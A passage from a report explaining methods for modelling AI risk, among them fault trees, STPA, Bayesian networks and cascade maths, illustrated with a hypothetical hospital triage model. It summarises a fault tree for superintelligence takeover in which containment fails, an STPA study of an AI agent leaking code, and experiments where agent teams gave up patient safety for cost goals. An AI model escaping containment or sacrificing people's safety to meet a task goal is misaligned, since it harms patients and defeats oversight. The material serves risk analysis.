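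Chin fills the gap with a borrowed fictional scenario and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic. But detail can also make a story too convincing. The 81-year-old woman in the triage example is easier to picture than "an older patient with sepsis", but very few of the 20 deaths will be of 81-year-old women. Adding that she arrives on a night when the senior nurse is ill makes the story more vivid but less likely. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more probable than a more general one that includes it.

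The analyst can remove each detail and ask whether the harm could still happen. They can drop the nurse's illness, since patients would also die on fully staffed nights. The same reasoning helps analysts avoid dismissing a risk too quickly. A scenario with bioweapons and drones will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, but that doesn't show that every other route to the same outcome is unlikely.

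Chains also go wrong when they leave out how people would respond. In the poisoned-document example, nobody notices the system sending data to a stranger. In Chin's chain for gradual loss of control, people lose their jobs and run out of money, but voters never demand help and no government raises benefits. Chin treats such measures as ways to manage the risk, so the chain describes what happens if they fail or never come. A reader who took it for a forecast would overestimate the danger.

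In the triage example, if a hospital notices the pattern after three months and the vendor withdraws the update everywhere, about five patients die instead of the 20 expected over a full year. But a response can also cause harm. If all 200 hospitals switch the model off on the same day, other patients will face long waits in departments that have cut their triage staff. The chain therefore needs a step for each response, with a probability that it comes late or not at all.

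### Joining figures from different populations

The total can be meaningless if the figures describe different groups, even when every step is sound and every figure is accurate. An analyst could easily make this mistake with the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in which 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

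For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions about election rules and procedures in ten states to six AI models. Of the 900 answers in English, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have seriously misled someone trying to vote. It is easy to multiply the two results:

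0.21 × 0.12 ≈ 0.025

This does not mean that AI misled one adult in 40. The 21% were interested in candidates and ballot issues, while the test was about how to vote. In the same poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, which matches the test more closely. Using that figure reduces the product to about 1.4%, which is still not a share of misled voters.

The poll counted adults, including some who never vote and some who only planned to use AI, while the test counted answers. A person who asks one question has a 12% chance of getting a seriously misleading answer. If errors are independent, a person who asks five has a 47% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.88⁵). Each model also answered the same number of questions, whereas the public probably uses some chatbots far more than others. This matters because the models differed widely. In English, OpenAI's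 GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. However, the researchers had to collect Meta's answers by a different method and warn against comparing them directly with the others.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their election rules were changing or in dispute, and they caution against treating the results as typical of the whole country. They also ran the test in June, three months before the poll, and developers may have changed their chatbots in between. Other errors probably make the product too low. For example, many people read AI-generated summaries above their search results and may not count this as using AI when a pollster asks.

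The calculation also leaves out what people do after getting a wrong answer. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. A voter who relied on that date would have missed the vote, but most people would have heard the right one from the news, a neighbour or a campaign. Someone given the wrong deadline for postal ballots loses nothing if they vote in person.

To count the people who lost their vote this way, researchers would need to follow one group of eligible voters through every step:

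voters who lose their vote = eligible voters × share who ask a chatbot how to vote × share of those who get a wrong answer × share of those who act on it × share of those who then fail to cast a valid ballot

Each share applies only to the people who remain from the step before. In the triage estimate, too, one in 50 has to be the death rate from delay among the patients the model misranks. A death rate from a study of all septic patients would be the wrong figure, because many of them are younger, have a fever or see a doctor at once.

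## Choosing a formal structure for the chain

The sepsis chain follows a single course of events in which every safeguard fails. But the vendor's tests might catch the fault, or a hospital might notice it within days. A formal structure lets the analyst include these alternatives and work out how likely each one is.

Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which kind of AI risk. The choice deserves care because it is hard to change later, and because teams that model the same risk with different structures may struggle to compare their results. The main candidates are:

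| Structure | What it shows | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | What could follow one starting event, and how likely each outcome is | The analyst knows the starting event, and safeguards act in a known order |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes could produce one unwanted event | Several safeguards would have to fail before the harm could happen |
| Control-loop analysis (STPA) | How people, organisations and software could fail to keep a process safe | Harm could happen without anything breaking |
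| Bayesian network | How the probability of one thing depends on others | Several steps share a cause, or new evidence keeps arriving |

### Event trees

An event tree usually branches where a safeguard could either work or fail. Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 each year that the vendor's developers release a faulty update for testing. The tests miss the fault with a probability of 0.3, in which case all 200 hospitals install the update. The hospitals then find the fault within a week (0.6) or only after three months (0.4). The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path:

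| Path | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty update | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tests catch the fault | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Tests miss it, hospitals find it within a week | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.018 |
| Tests miss it, hospitals find it after three months | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.012 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, which is a quick check that the tree covers every possibility exactly once.

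At the earlier rate of 20 deaths a year, about 0.4 patients die in a week and five in three months. The expected harm is therefore:

0.018 × 0.4 + 0.012 × 5 ≈ 0.067 deaths a year

That is about one death every 15 years. Slow discovery is less likely than quick discovery but accounts for about 90% of the expected deaths.

As in the voting example, each figure must describe only the cases that remain after the previous step. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) applies the same rule to a rocket fuel leak, where the chance of ignition must be the chance for leaks large enough to explode.

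An event tree with ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 paths, so analysts cut branches that no longer matter. The triage tree's three questions could produce eight paths, but it has only four because there is no need to ask how quickly hospitals would find a fault that never reached them. Each starting event also needs its own tree, so a failure of the model's servers would require another one.

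The branches can also be too coarse. Hospitals could find the fault after five weeks, but this tree allows only one week or three months. An analyst could add more branches, but each would need its own probability.

### Fault trees

The event tree includes a 0.4 chance of slow discovery but does not explain it. A fault tree can do so by working back from the unwanted event, called the top event. An AND gate means that all the causes below it have to occur. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the slow case, the tree might look like this:

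- Top event: a faulty update stays in use for three months (AND)
  - A: The vendor's developers release a faulty update for testing
  - The tests miss the fault (OR)
    - B: The test set contains no older septic patients without a fever
    - C: The test set contains some, but nobody looks at their results
  - Hospitals do not find the fault in the first week (AND)
    - D: No nurse reports the low rankings
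    - E: The weekly audit of sepsis cases misses the pattern

Suppose B has a probability of 0.25 and C has 0.05. They cannot both happen, so their probabilities add up to 0.3, the chance that the tests miss the fault. If no nurse reports the rankings in 80% of the remaining cases, and the audit also misses the pattern in half of those, the chance of slow discovery is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The top event then has a probability of 0.012, as in the event tree.

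A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were missing. This tree has two, A-B-D-E with a probability of 0.01 and A-C-D-E with a probability of 0.002. Adding the missing patients to the test set would therefore prevent more harm than reading the results more carefully. D and E belong to both sets, so a reliable audit would block both routes.

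Analysts can easily miss a cause by working back too quickly. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise asking only for the immediate cause at each level, which they call the "Think Small" rule. Suppose the vendor has received no warning about the sepsis fault. An analyst might jump straight to "nobody noticed", but the immediate cause is either that nobody sent a warning or that someone sent one and it got lost. A lost warning calls for a better reporting line, and more observant nurses would not help.

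They also have a "No Miracles" rule, which forbids the analyst from counting on a lucky breakdown to stop the chain. In the triage case, the analyst should assume that the hospitals' computers will install the faulty update normally.

#### When safeguards fail together

Backups make a system look very safe if the analyst assumes they fail independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a common cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. Typical common causes are a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed and a mistake that a maintenance crew repeated on every component.

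Suppose the vendor's test set and the hospitals' audit both take their septic patients from one database, which includes only patients who had a fever. B and E now have a single cause. Whenever the database causes the tests to miss the fault, the audit will miss it too, so the first cut set shrinks from four events to three and its probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

The analyst has to give the shared cause the same name wherever it appears in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that otherwise the calculation will treat one failure as two and make the system look safer than it is.

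#### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, made early use of a fault tree for AI. An artificial superintelligence would be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The top event is a global catastrophe that such a system causes after gaining decisive power over humanity. Six conditions all have to hold:

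- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed AI" that is able to start this process.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

OR gates lower in the tree show different ways to meet a condition. Developers could build a seed AI to a new design, for example, or by copying a whole human brain into software. The second route has its own AND gate, because developers would have to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

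Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure about some of the gates, and marked two of them "AND/OR?". One of the two joins the safety measures that developers build into the seed AI with those they take while it improves itself. It should be an AND gate if either kind of measure is enough to make the AI's goals safe, because both kinds would have to fail before the goals became unsafe. It should be an OR gate if the AI needs both kinds, because one failure would be enough.

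If each kind of measure independently has a 10% chance of failing, the combined failure probability is 1% with an AND gate and 19% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the model. An analyst who thought both versions equally likely would get 10%.

AND and OR gates are easy to confuse, even in a careful model. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but when they restate the point in the next sentence, they require both conditions.

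#### Feedback and unexpected actions

Trees handle feedback poorly. In the earlier retraining example, the triage model's mistakes distort the records that train its next version. A tree that included this loop would list the model's error as its own cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops, so that when two systems depend on each other, the tree for one includes only the internal failures of the other. An analyst could instead give each version of the triage model its own event, but this becomes clumsy when an error grows over many versions.

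Fault trees also tend to leave out unexpected actions. Stamatelatos and colleagues include human errors such as failing to follow a procedure, but usually not the wrong things people might do instead, because the possibilities have no clear limit. This is a serious gap for AI systems that can take many kinds of action.

### Control-loop analysis

Trees are useful for showing how failures combine, but harm can also occur when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers could have expected. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had not broken, but nobody had included the false signals in the software's requirements.

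System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for problems of this kind by treating safety as a matter of control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a computer program. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next action based on its process model, which is its picture of what is going on. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this loop with a spacecraft whose controller disables the thruster in mid-air because a false signal indicates that the craft has touched down.

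The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws the controllers with their actions and feedback. The third stage is to look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. STPA has four prompts for finding them. If the action is "the vendor suspends the triage model", they might produce this list:

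| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The vendor keeps the model running while it misranks septic patients |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The vendor suspends the model while hospitals lack the staff to sort patients by hand |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vendor suspends the model three months after the fault appears |
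| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The vendor restarts the model before fixing the fault |

Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry describe the situation that makes the action unsafe. "The vendor keeps the model running and patients die" gives the result but not the situation, so it doesn't help the analyst decide when the vendor should act. The analyst can turn a good entry into a rule, such as "the vendor must suspend the model within a day of learning that it misranks septic patients".

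In the last stage, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a correct one might not take effect. For example, the vendor might keep the model running because it sees that waiting times have fallen but never hears the nurses' complaints, which stop at hospital IT desks. Or the vendor might suspend the model, but some hospitals keep running a local copy.

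STPA could also have exposed the hospital rule that ties nurses' rechecks to a patient's rank, because the rule makes the feedback on a ranking depend on the ranking itself.

#### What Mylius found for frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Frontier AI developers' safety policies mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way to find hazards. Mylius took a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and looked for ways the company's confidential code could leak.

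The analysis identified several unsafe actions for each control action, and Mylius traced four of them to possible causes. Some causes were technical, such as a software bug, and others were human or organisational. For example, a reviewer might trust the AI too much, or security staff might lack the authority to shut it down when managers want a project finished. Tests of the AI model alone would not reveal this lack of authority.

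Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. However, the study only demonstrates STPA on a hypothetical system, and the original safety argument was a sketch not meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that it matched or beat the older methods in every comparison, at lower cost.

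The staff time required may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

#### The case against probabilities

STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this appropriate because software and people do not fail at random the way worn-out parts do. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

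The objection is strongest for faults that nobody has thought of, since analysts can only assign probabilities to faults they have listed, and weaker for steps that people can count, such as how often nurses overrule a ranking. A hospital that can afford only one new safeguard also needs some idea of which failure is more likely. An analyst can therefore use STPA to find ways control might fail, then use a tree or a network to estimate how likely the most important ones are.

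### Bayesian networks

The event tree used 0.4 for slow discovery because that was the figure for faults that the tests had missed. Suppose hospitals would be slow to find only 0.2 of all faulty updates if every one of them reached the wards. An analyst who treated testing and discovery as independent would use that figure instead:

Treated as independent: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006

Correct: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012

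The first answer is half the correct value because a fault that is hard to find in tests is often hard to find in hospitals too.

A Bayesian network can include the reason for this link. Each variable is a point in a diagram, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

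In the triage example, the analyst could add a variable for whether a fault is "narrow", meaning that it affects only patients with unusual symptoms. Suppose a quarter of faults are narrow. Arrows run from this variable to the two safeguards, which have the following probabilities:

| | Narrow fault | Broad fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hospitals would be slow to find it | 0.5 | 0.1 |

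Among faults of the same type, the safeguards are independent. Taking both types together, the tests still miss 0.3 of faults and hospitals would still be slow to find 0.2. The probability that a fault gets past both is:

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12

Dividing by the 0.3 that get past the tests gives 0.4, the correct figure for slow discovery.

Analysts can also use the same network to reason backward from evidence. A new fault has a 25% chance of being narrow. If it gets past the tests, that chance rises to 75%, and if hospitals also fail to find it in the first week, to about 94%. An engineer looking for undiscovered faults in the current version should therefore start with patients who have unusual symptoms.

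Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk because they tend to overlook links between events. One reason may be that such links require many estimates. A yes-or-no variable needs two probabilities if one other yes-or-no variable points to it, eight if three do, and 1,024 if ten do. Analysts rarely have enough data to estimate them all, so they have to rely on expert judgement or leave out some of the links.

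Even listing the possible links is a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops either. To include the retraining problem, an analyst would have to add a new set of variables for each version of the triage model, which increases the number of probabilities again. Jackson and colleagues note the same limit in a network proposed for setting thresholds for AI-related cyber risk.

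### A model of existential risk and expert disagreement

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive software model of how AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The model is an influence diagram, which is similar to a Bayesian network but can also include decisions. Its core is the argument about power-seeking AI mentioned earlier, which Joe Carlsmith set out as a series of claims in a 2022 report. The first claim is that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position.

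A user enters six probabilities, and the software multiplies them. Each probability should be conditional on the earlier claims being true. Carlsmith's own estimates give about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, the usual end date.

Experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave very different estimates, and a few were reluctant to accept how it divided the problem. The software lets users compare the experts' results or give some experts more weight than others. Users can also give weight to broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. Users set the weights by their own judgement, so two people can still reach very different estimates, but they can see which assumptions they disagree on.

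The software can also fit a probability distribution to the experts' answers to each question, which gives a range of possible opinions about the risk. In one example, the chance of catastrophe is below 1% in half of these opinions and above 15% in a tenth of them.

The median of such a range can be misleading. As the software adds uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, even though there is no new evidence that the risk is lower. For example, suppose two steps both have to happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09, but their mean is 0.25, the same as if each step had a probability of 0.5.

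The article recommends using the mean for decisions. The same uncertainty can raise the median risk instead of lowering it if the analyst assumes that catastrophe happens unless people solve six problems.

But the mean is reliable only if the model properly accounts for dependence between the estimates. The software treats the six estimates as independent, as if an expert who was pessimistic about one step were no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. The article concedes that this is probably untrue. If the two steps in the simpler case are always both 0.1 or both 0.9, the mean risk rises from 0.25 to 0.41. With six such steps, it rises from about 0.016 to 0.27, which is 17 times as high.

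## Modelling how harm spreads and grows

In the worst branch of the event tree, the faulty triage model kills five patients before the hospitals find the fault. The harm may continue after the vendor withdraws the update. Together, the 200 hospitals see 10 million patients a year. Suppose news of the fault makes one in 1,000 of these patients stay at home when they fall ill the following year, and one in 500 of those dies as a result. That would add 20 deaths, four times as many as the fault caused directly.

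Wisakanto and colleagues call a pathway direct if the harm follows quickly, as when an attacker uses a security flaw to take over a system. A systemic pathway runs through many connected effects and can change how institutions work. Their example is AI-generated misinformation, which can erode trust in institutions and make collective decisions worse.

Direct harm is usually easier to trace than systemic harm. A doctor can compare the time a patient arrived with the time her treatment began, but systemic harm may have no clear date. If hospitals rely on the triage model for years, they may stop training nurses to sort patients by hand. Ending the training causes no immediate deaths, but it makes the model's next fault more damaging and the model harder to stop using. This is a feedback loop, because reliance on the model leads to more reliance.

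Chin connects such non-linear pathways with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex and tightly coupled system, where there is little slack between the parts, small failures can interact and cause a catastrophe even though each part seems to work as intended. A supply chain that keeps almost no spare stock is one such system. Chin considers traditional risk management adequate for linear pathways and recommends methods such as STPA for non-linear ones.

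### The 26 propagation operators

CARMA's method includes a list of 26 propagation operators, the mechanisms that carry risk from one step to the next. For each scenario, assessors check which operators on the list could plausibly apply, then write and rate a new scenario for each one.

| Category | Operators | One of them in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregates | Accumulation, correlation | Correlation: 200 hospitals misrank the same kind of patient |
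| Periodic | Accrual, compounding, latent gain of function | Latent gain of function: a larger version of the model can predict which nurses will overrule it |
| Deviated outputs | Adversarial exploitation, targeted misuse, untargeted misuse, malfunction, enabling unplanned automation | Untargeted misuse: a tired doctor asks the model about drug doses |
| Alignment modification | Misalignment, malignment, disalignment, realignment | Realignment: the vendor corrects the sepsis fault, and the model starts to rank heart attacks too low |
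| Distributive | Skew, allocation, automation by people with bad intentions, entrainment | Allocation: managers move nurses away from patients whom the model ranks low |
| Information asymmetry | External opacity of use, internal opacity of function | External opacity: the vendor doesn't know that nurses have stopped checking the queue |
| Sociotechnical diffusion | Psychological, physiological, social, political, environmental and economic effects | Social effect: families lose trust in emergency departments |

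Accumulation means small harms add up to a large one. If a badly designed screen adds 30 seconds to a nurse's work on each patient, nobody will report it as an incident. Across 10 million patients a year, the delay takes up about 83,000 hours of nursing time.

Correlation can cause harm that tests of single cases don't show, because the harm emerges when many users or copies of a system make the same decision. Risk also accrues over time, so an event that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over a longer period.

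Compounding here means that a harm appears only when something else also goes wrong or unusual conditions coincide, which is narrower than its meaning in finance. The sepsis fault may do little damage while nurses have time to look at everyone in the waiting room, but it could kill someone on a night when half the nurses have flu.

Entrainment is pressure to keep using a system. It includes habits and addictions, but also changes in jobs and organisations, such as cuts in triage staff.

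A system can be opaque in how it is used or in how it works. If outsiders can't see how hospitals use the triage model, regulators won't know that anything needs correcting. If nobody can see why the model ranks a patient low, staff may get used to accepting decisions that no one can justify.

Wisakanto and colleagues combine several operators in a healthcare example. An AI system makes biased diagnoses (skew), and the small harms add up. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, which put the same group of patients at a disadvantage (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to depend on them (entrainment). The result is worse public health among vulnerable people.

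The example uses "accrual" for small harms adding up, which the list defines as accumulation. An analyst calculates accumulation by multiplying a small harm by the number of times it happens, but calculates accrual by working out the chance that a large harm happens at least once.

#### Causes and destinations on the list

An operator should explain how a harm at one step becomes a different or larger harm at the next, but many entries don't. Malfunction, the three kinds of misuse or attack, and most of the alignment entries describe how harm starts, and the six "effects" at the end describe what it affects. An analyst who writes "economic effect" between a hospital scandal and a recession hasn't explained how the scandal led to the recession.

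On a strict reading, about a dozen of the 26 are ways that harm spreads or grows. Even some of these work indirectly. Opacity, for example, stops people from noticing and correcting harm but doesn't spread it directly.

The loose list is still useful for brainstorming, one of its purposes. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest generating new pathways by applying different operators to an existing one, and "malfunction" may well prompt a useful idea. But when assessors estimate likelihoods, they may count the same event twice if the chain already starts with a malfunction and they add malfunction again as an operator.

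Few assessors will be able to measure an operator's effect. Wisakanto and colleagues allow three levels of rigour, from validated simulations to a purely qualitative description, and expect structured expert judgement to be the most common choice for steps that pass through society. Accrual, correlation and cascades are easier to handle because they have simple formulas.

### How small chances and shared faults add up

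In the event tree, there is a 1.2% chance each year that a faulty update stays in use for three months. The calculation is the same as for the earlier example of server failures. With a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one such event in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Multiplying a 1.2% annual risk by ten years gives 12%, which is close enough. But over 100 years, multiplication would give an impossible 120%, while the correct answer is about 70%.

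The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, but either assumption could be wrong. The ten-year chance rises to about 21% if the vendor releases updates twice as often and each is as risky as before. It falls to 2.4% if the vendor learns from its mistakes and halves the risk every year.

Correlation affects how many hospitals have the fault at once. Suppose each hospital used its own triage model, with the same 1.2% yearly chance of a lasting fault, and the faults were independent:

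| In one year | One shared model | 200 independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals with the fault | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Chance that at least one hospital has it | 1.2% | 91% |
| Chance that ten or more have it | 1.2% | About 1 in 5,700 |
| Chance that all 200 have it | 1.2% | Practically zero |

Sharing a model doesn't change the average number of hospitals affected, but it replaces frequent small problems with rare, very large ones. If each affected hospital suffered the same harm regardless of how many others were affected, the expected number of deaths would also stay the same.

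But hospitals depend on one another. A department that has to switch off its model can send ambulances to its neighbours, but if 200 departments have to switch off the same model on the same day, the ambulances have nowhere to go. The harm then grows faster than the number of hospitals affected, so the shared model is more dangerous than separate ones even though its average failure rate is no higher. A shared model could still be the better choice if the vendor can test it much more thoroughly than any hospital could test its own.

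Buying from several vendors helps less if a common cause can affect all their products, as it can with backups. If four vendors each supply 50 hospitals and each vendor's model independently has a 1.2% chance of a lasting fault in a given year, the chance that all four have one in the same year is 0.012⁴, or about 1 in 48 million. If a tenth of each vendor's faults come from a general language model that all four products run on, the chance rises to at least 0.12%, or about 1 in 830.

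### Cascades

Correlated hospital failures share a cause, whereas in a cascade one failure causes the next. For example, an overcrowded emergency department turns ambulances away, and the extra patients overwhelm a second department, which then turns ambulances away too.

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One overwhelmed department leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

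1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total rises steeply as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. When R is 1 or above, the total has no finite value. Some cascades will still die out by chance, but others will continue until no departments are left to overwhelm or conditions change.

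An analyst who knows only that R lies between 0.8 and 0.98 therefore has to report a range of 5 to 50 for the total. Past cascades may not narrow this range much, because most are short even when the average is long. If further failures happen independently and at random, about 41% of cascades with an R of 0.9 end with the first department. A region could see several harmless overflows and wrongly conclude that the problem never spreads.

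The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 combined a shared fault with cascades. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Each computer received the fault directly from CrowdStrike, not from another computer. The disruption then spread because many of the computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, where other work depended on them. At Delta Air Lines, the system that matches crews to flights fell behind, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its main rivals recovered sooner from the same fault. To predict that difference, an analyst would have needed to know how each airline reassigns its crews, not just what was wrong with the file.

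### When many decisions depend on similar models

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture". In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is more accurate than every alternative, because everyone who adopts it makes the same errors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their much-cited argument.

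Hiring is the usual example of how a shared model can spread harm. Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If they all use the same screening model, and so make the same errors, the chance is 20%.

Employers who buy from different AI companies may still be closer to the second figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one reason.

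These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. A surprising event would therefore make any three sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they shared no sources. Some answers may also have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which suits screening better.

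It is less clear how much harm this does. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. Raghavan had helped start the debate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible welfare loss in a model hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models exclude some groups from jobs more than others.

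These results can be compatible. Employers with a fixed number of jobs will fill them even if they all reject the same good applicant. Total output may hardly change, but that applicant stays unemployed. A pathway model that ends in "the economy" could miss this harm, while one that ends in "individuals' economic opportunities" would include it.

Similar models can also cause harm even when testing any one of them would reveal no error. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. The agents received a routing tip and, in some runs, a warning that others might follow the tip. With the warning, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. It is sensible for one driver to avoid the road that others are likely to take, but when all the drivers reason this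 way, they end up on the same road.

### Groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a file system or a calendar. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that analysts can't test one agent and assume that a group of them will behave the same way.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. In one task, which resembles the triage example, the agents used 400 patient records to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers then tested the software on 100 other records.

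The instructions said the software should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of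 a good result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody ran the finished software on real records. Agents that noticed missed cases were more likely to treat them as someone else's problem. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to about four points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

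This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the poor checking and the poor software. They also used an AI model to label the transcripts and told it how each run had turned out. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

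Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code. Hospitals could do the same for the triage model, since the vendor, the IT department and the nurses may each assume that somebody else is watching for missed sepsis. None of CARMA's 26 operators describes this diffusion of responsibility, so an assessor who relies on the list could easily overlook it.

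The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and compete for something limited, such as appointments at a full clinic. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, they compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent per person | One agent for everyone |
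|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI computing | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with details arriving over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

The agents in the table could message one another. In the computing task, teams without messaging reached only 7%. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to take part. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

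More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants placed group orders, one person's special request almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases the agent paid before reading it.

Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each worked only in its own setting. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of cases when the agents had clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on what they heard. The single agent without those instructions succeeded in 84%. For the group orders, the researchers repeated runs that had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 46% of repeats when nothing was changed, and in 73% when the software blocked payment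 until the agent had read its messages.

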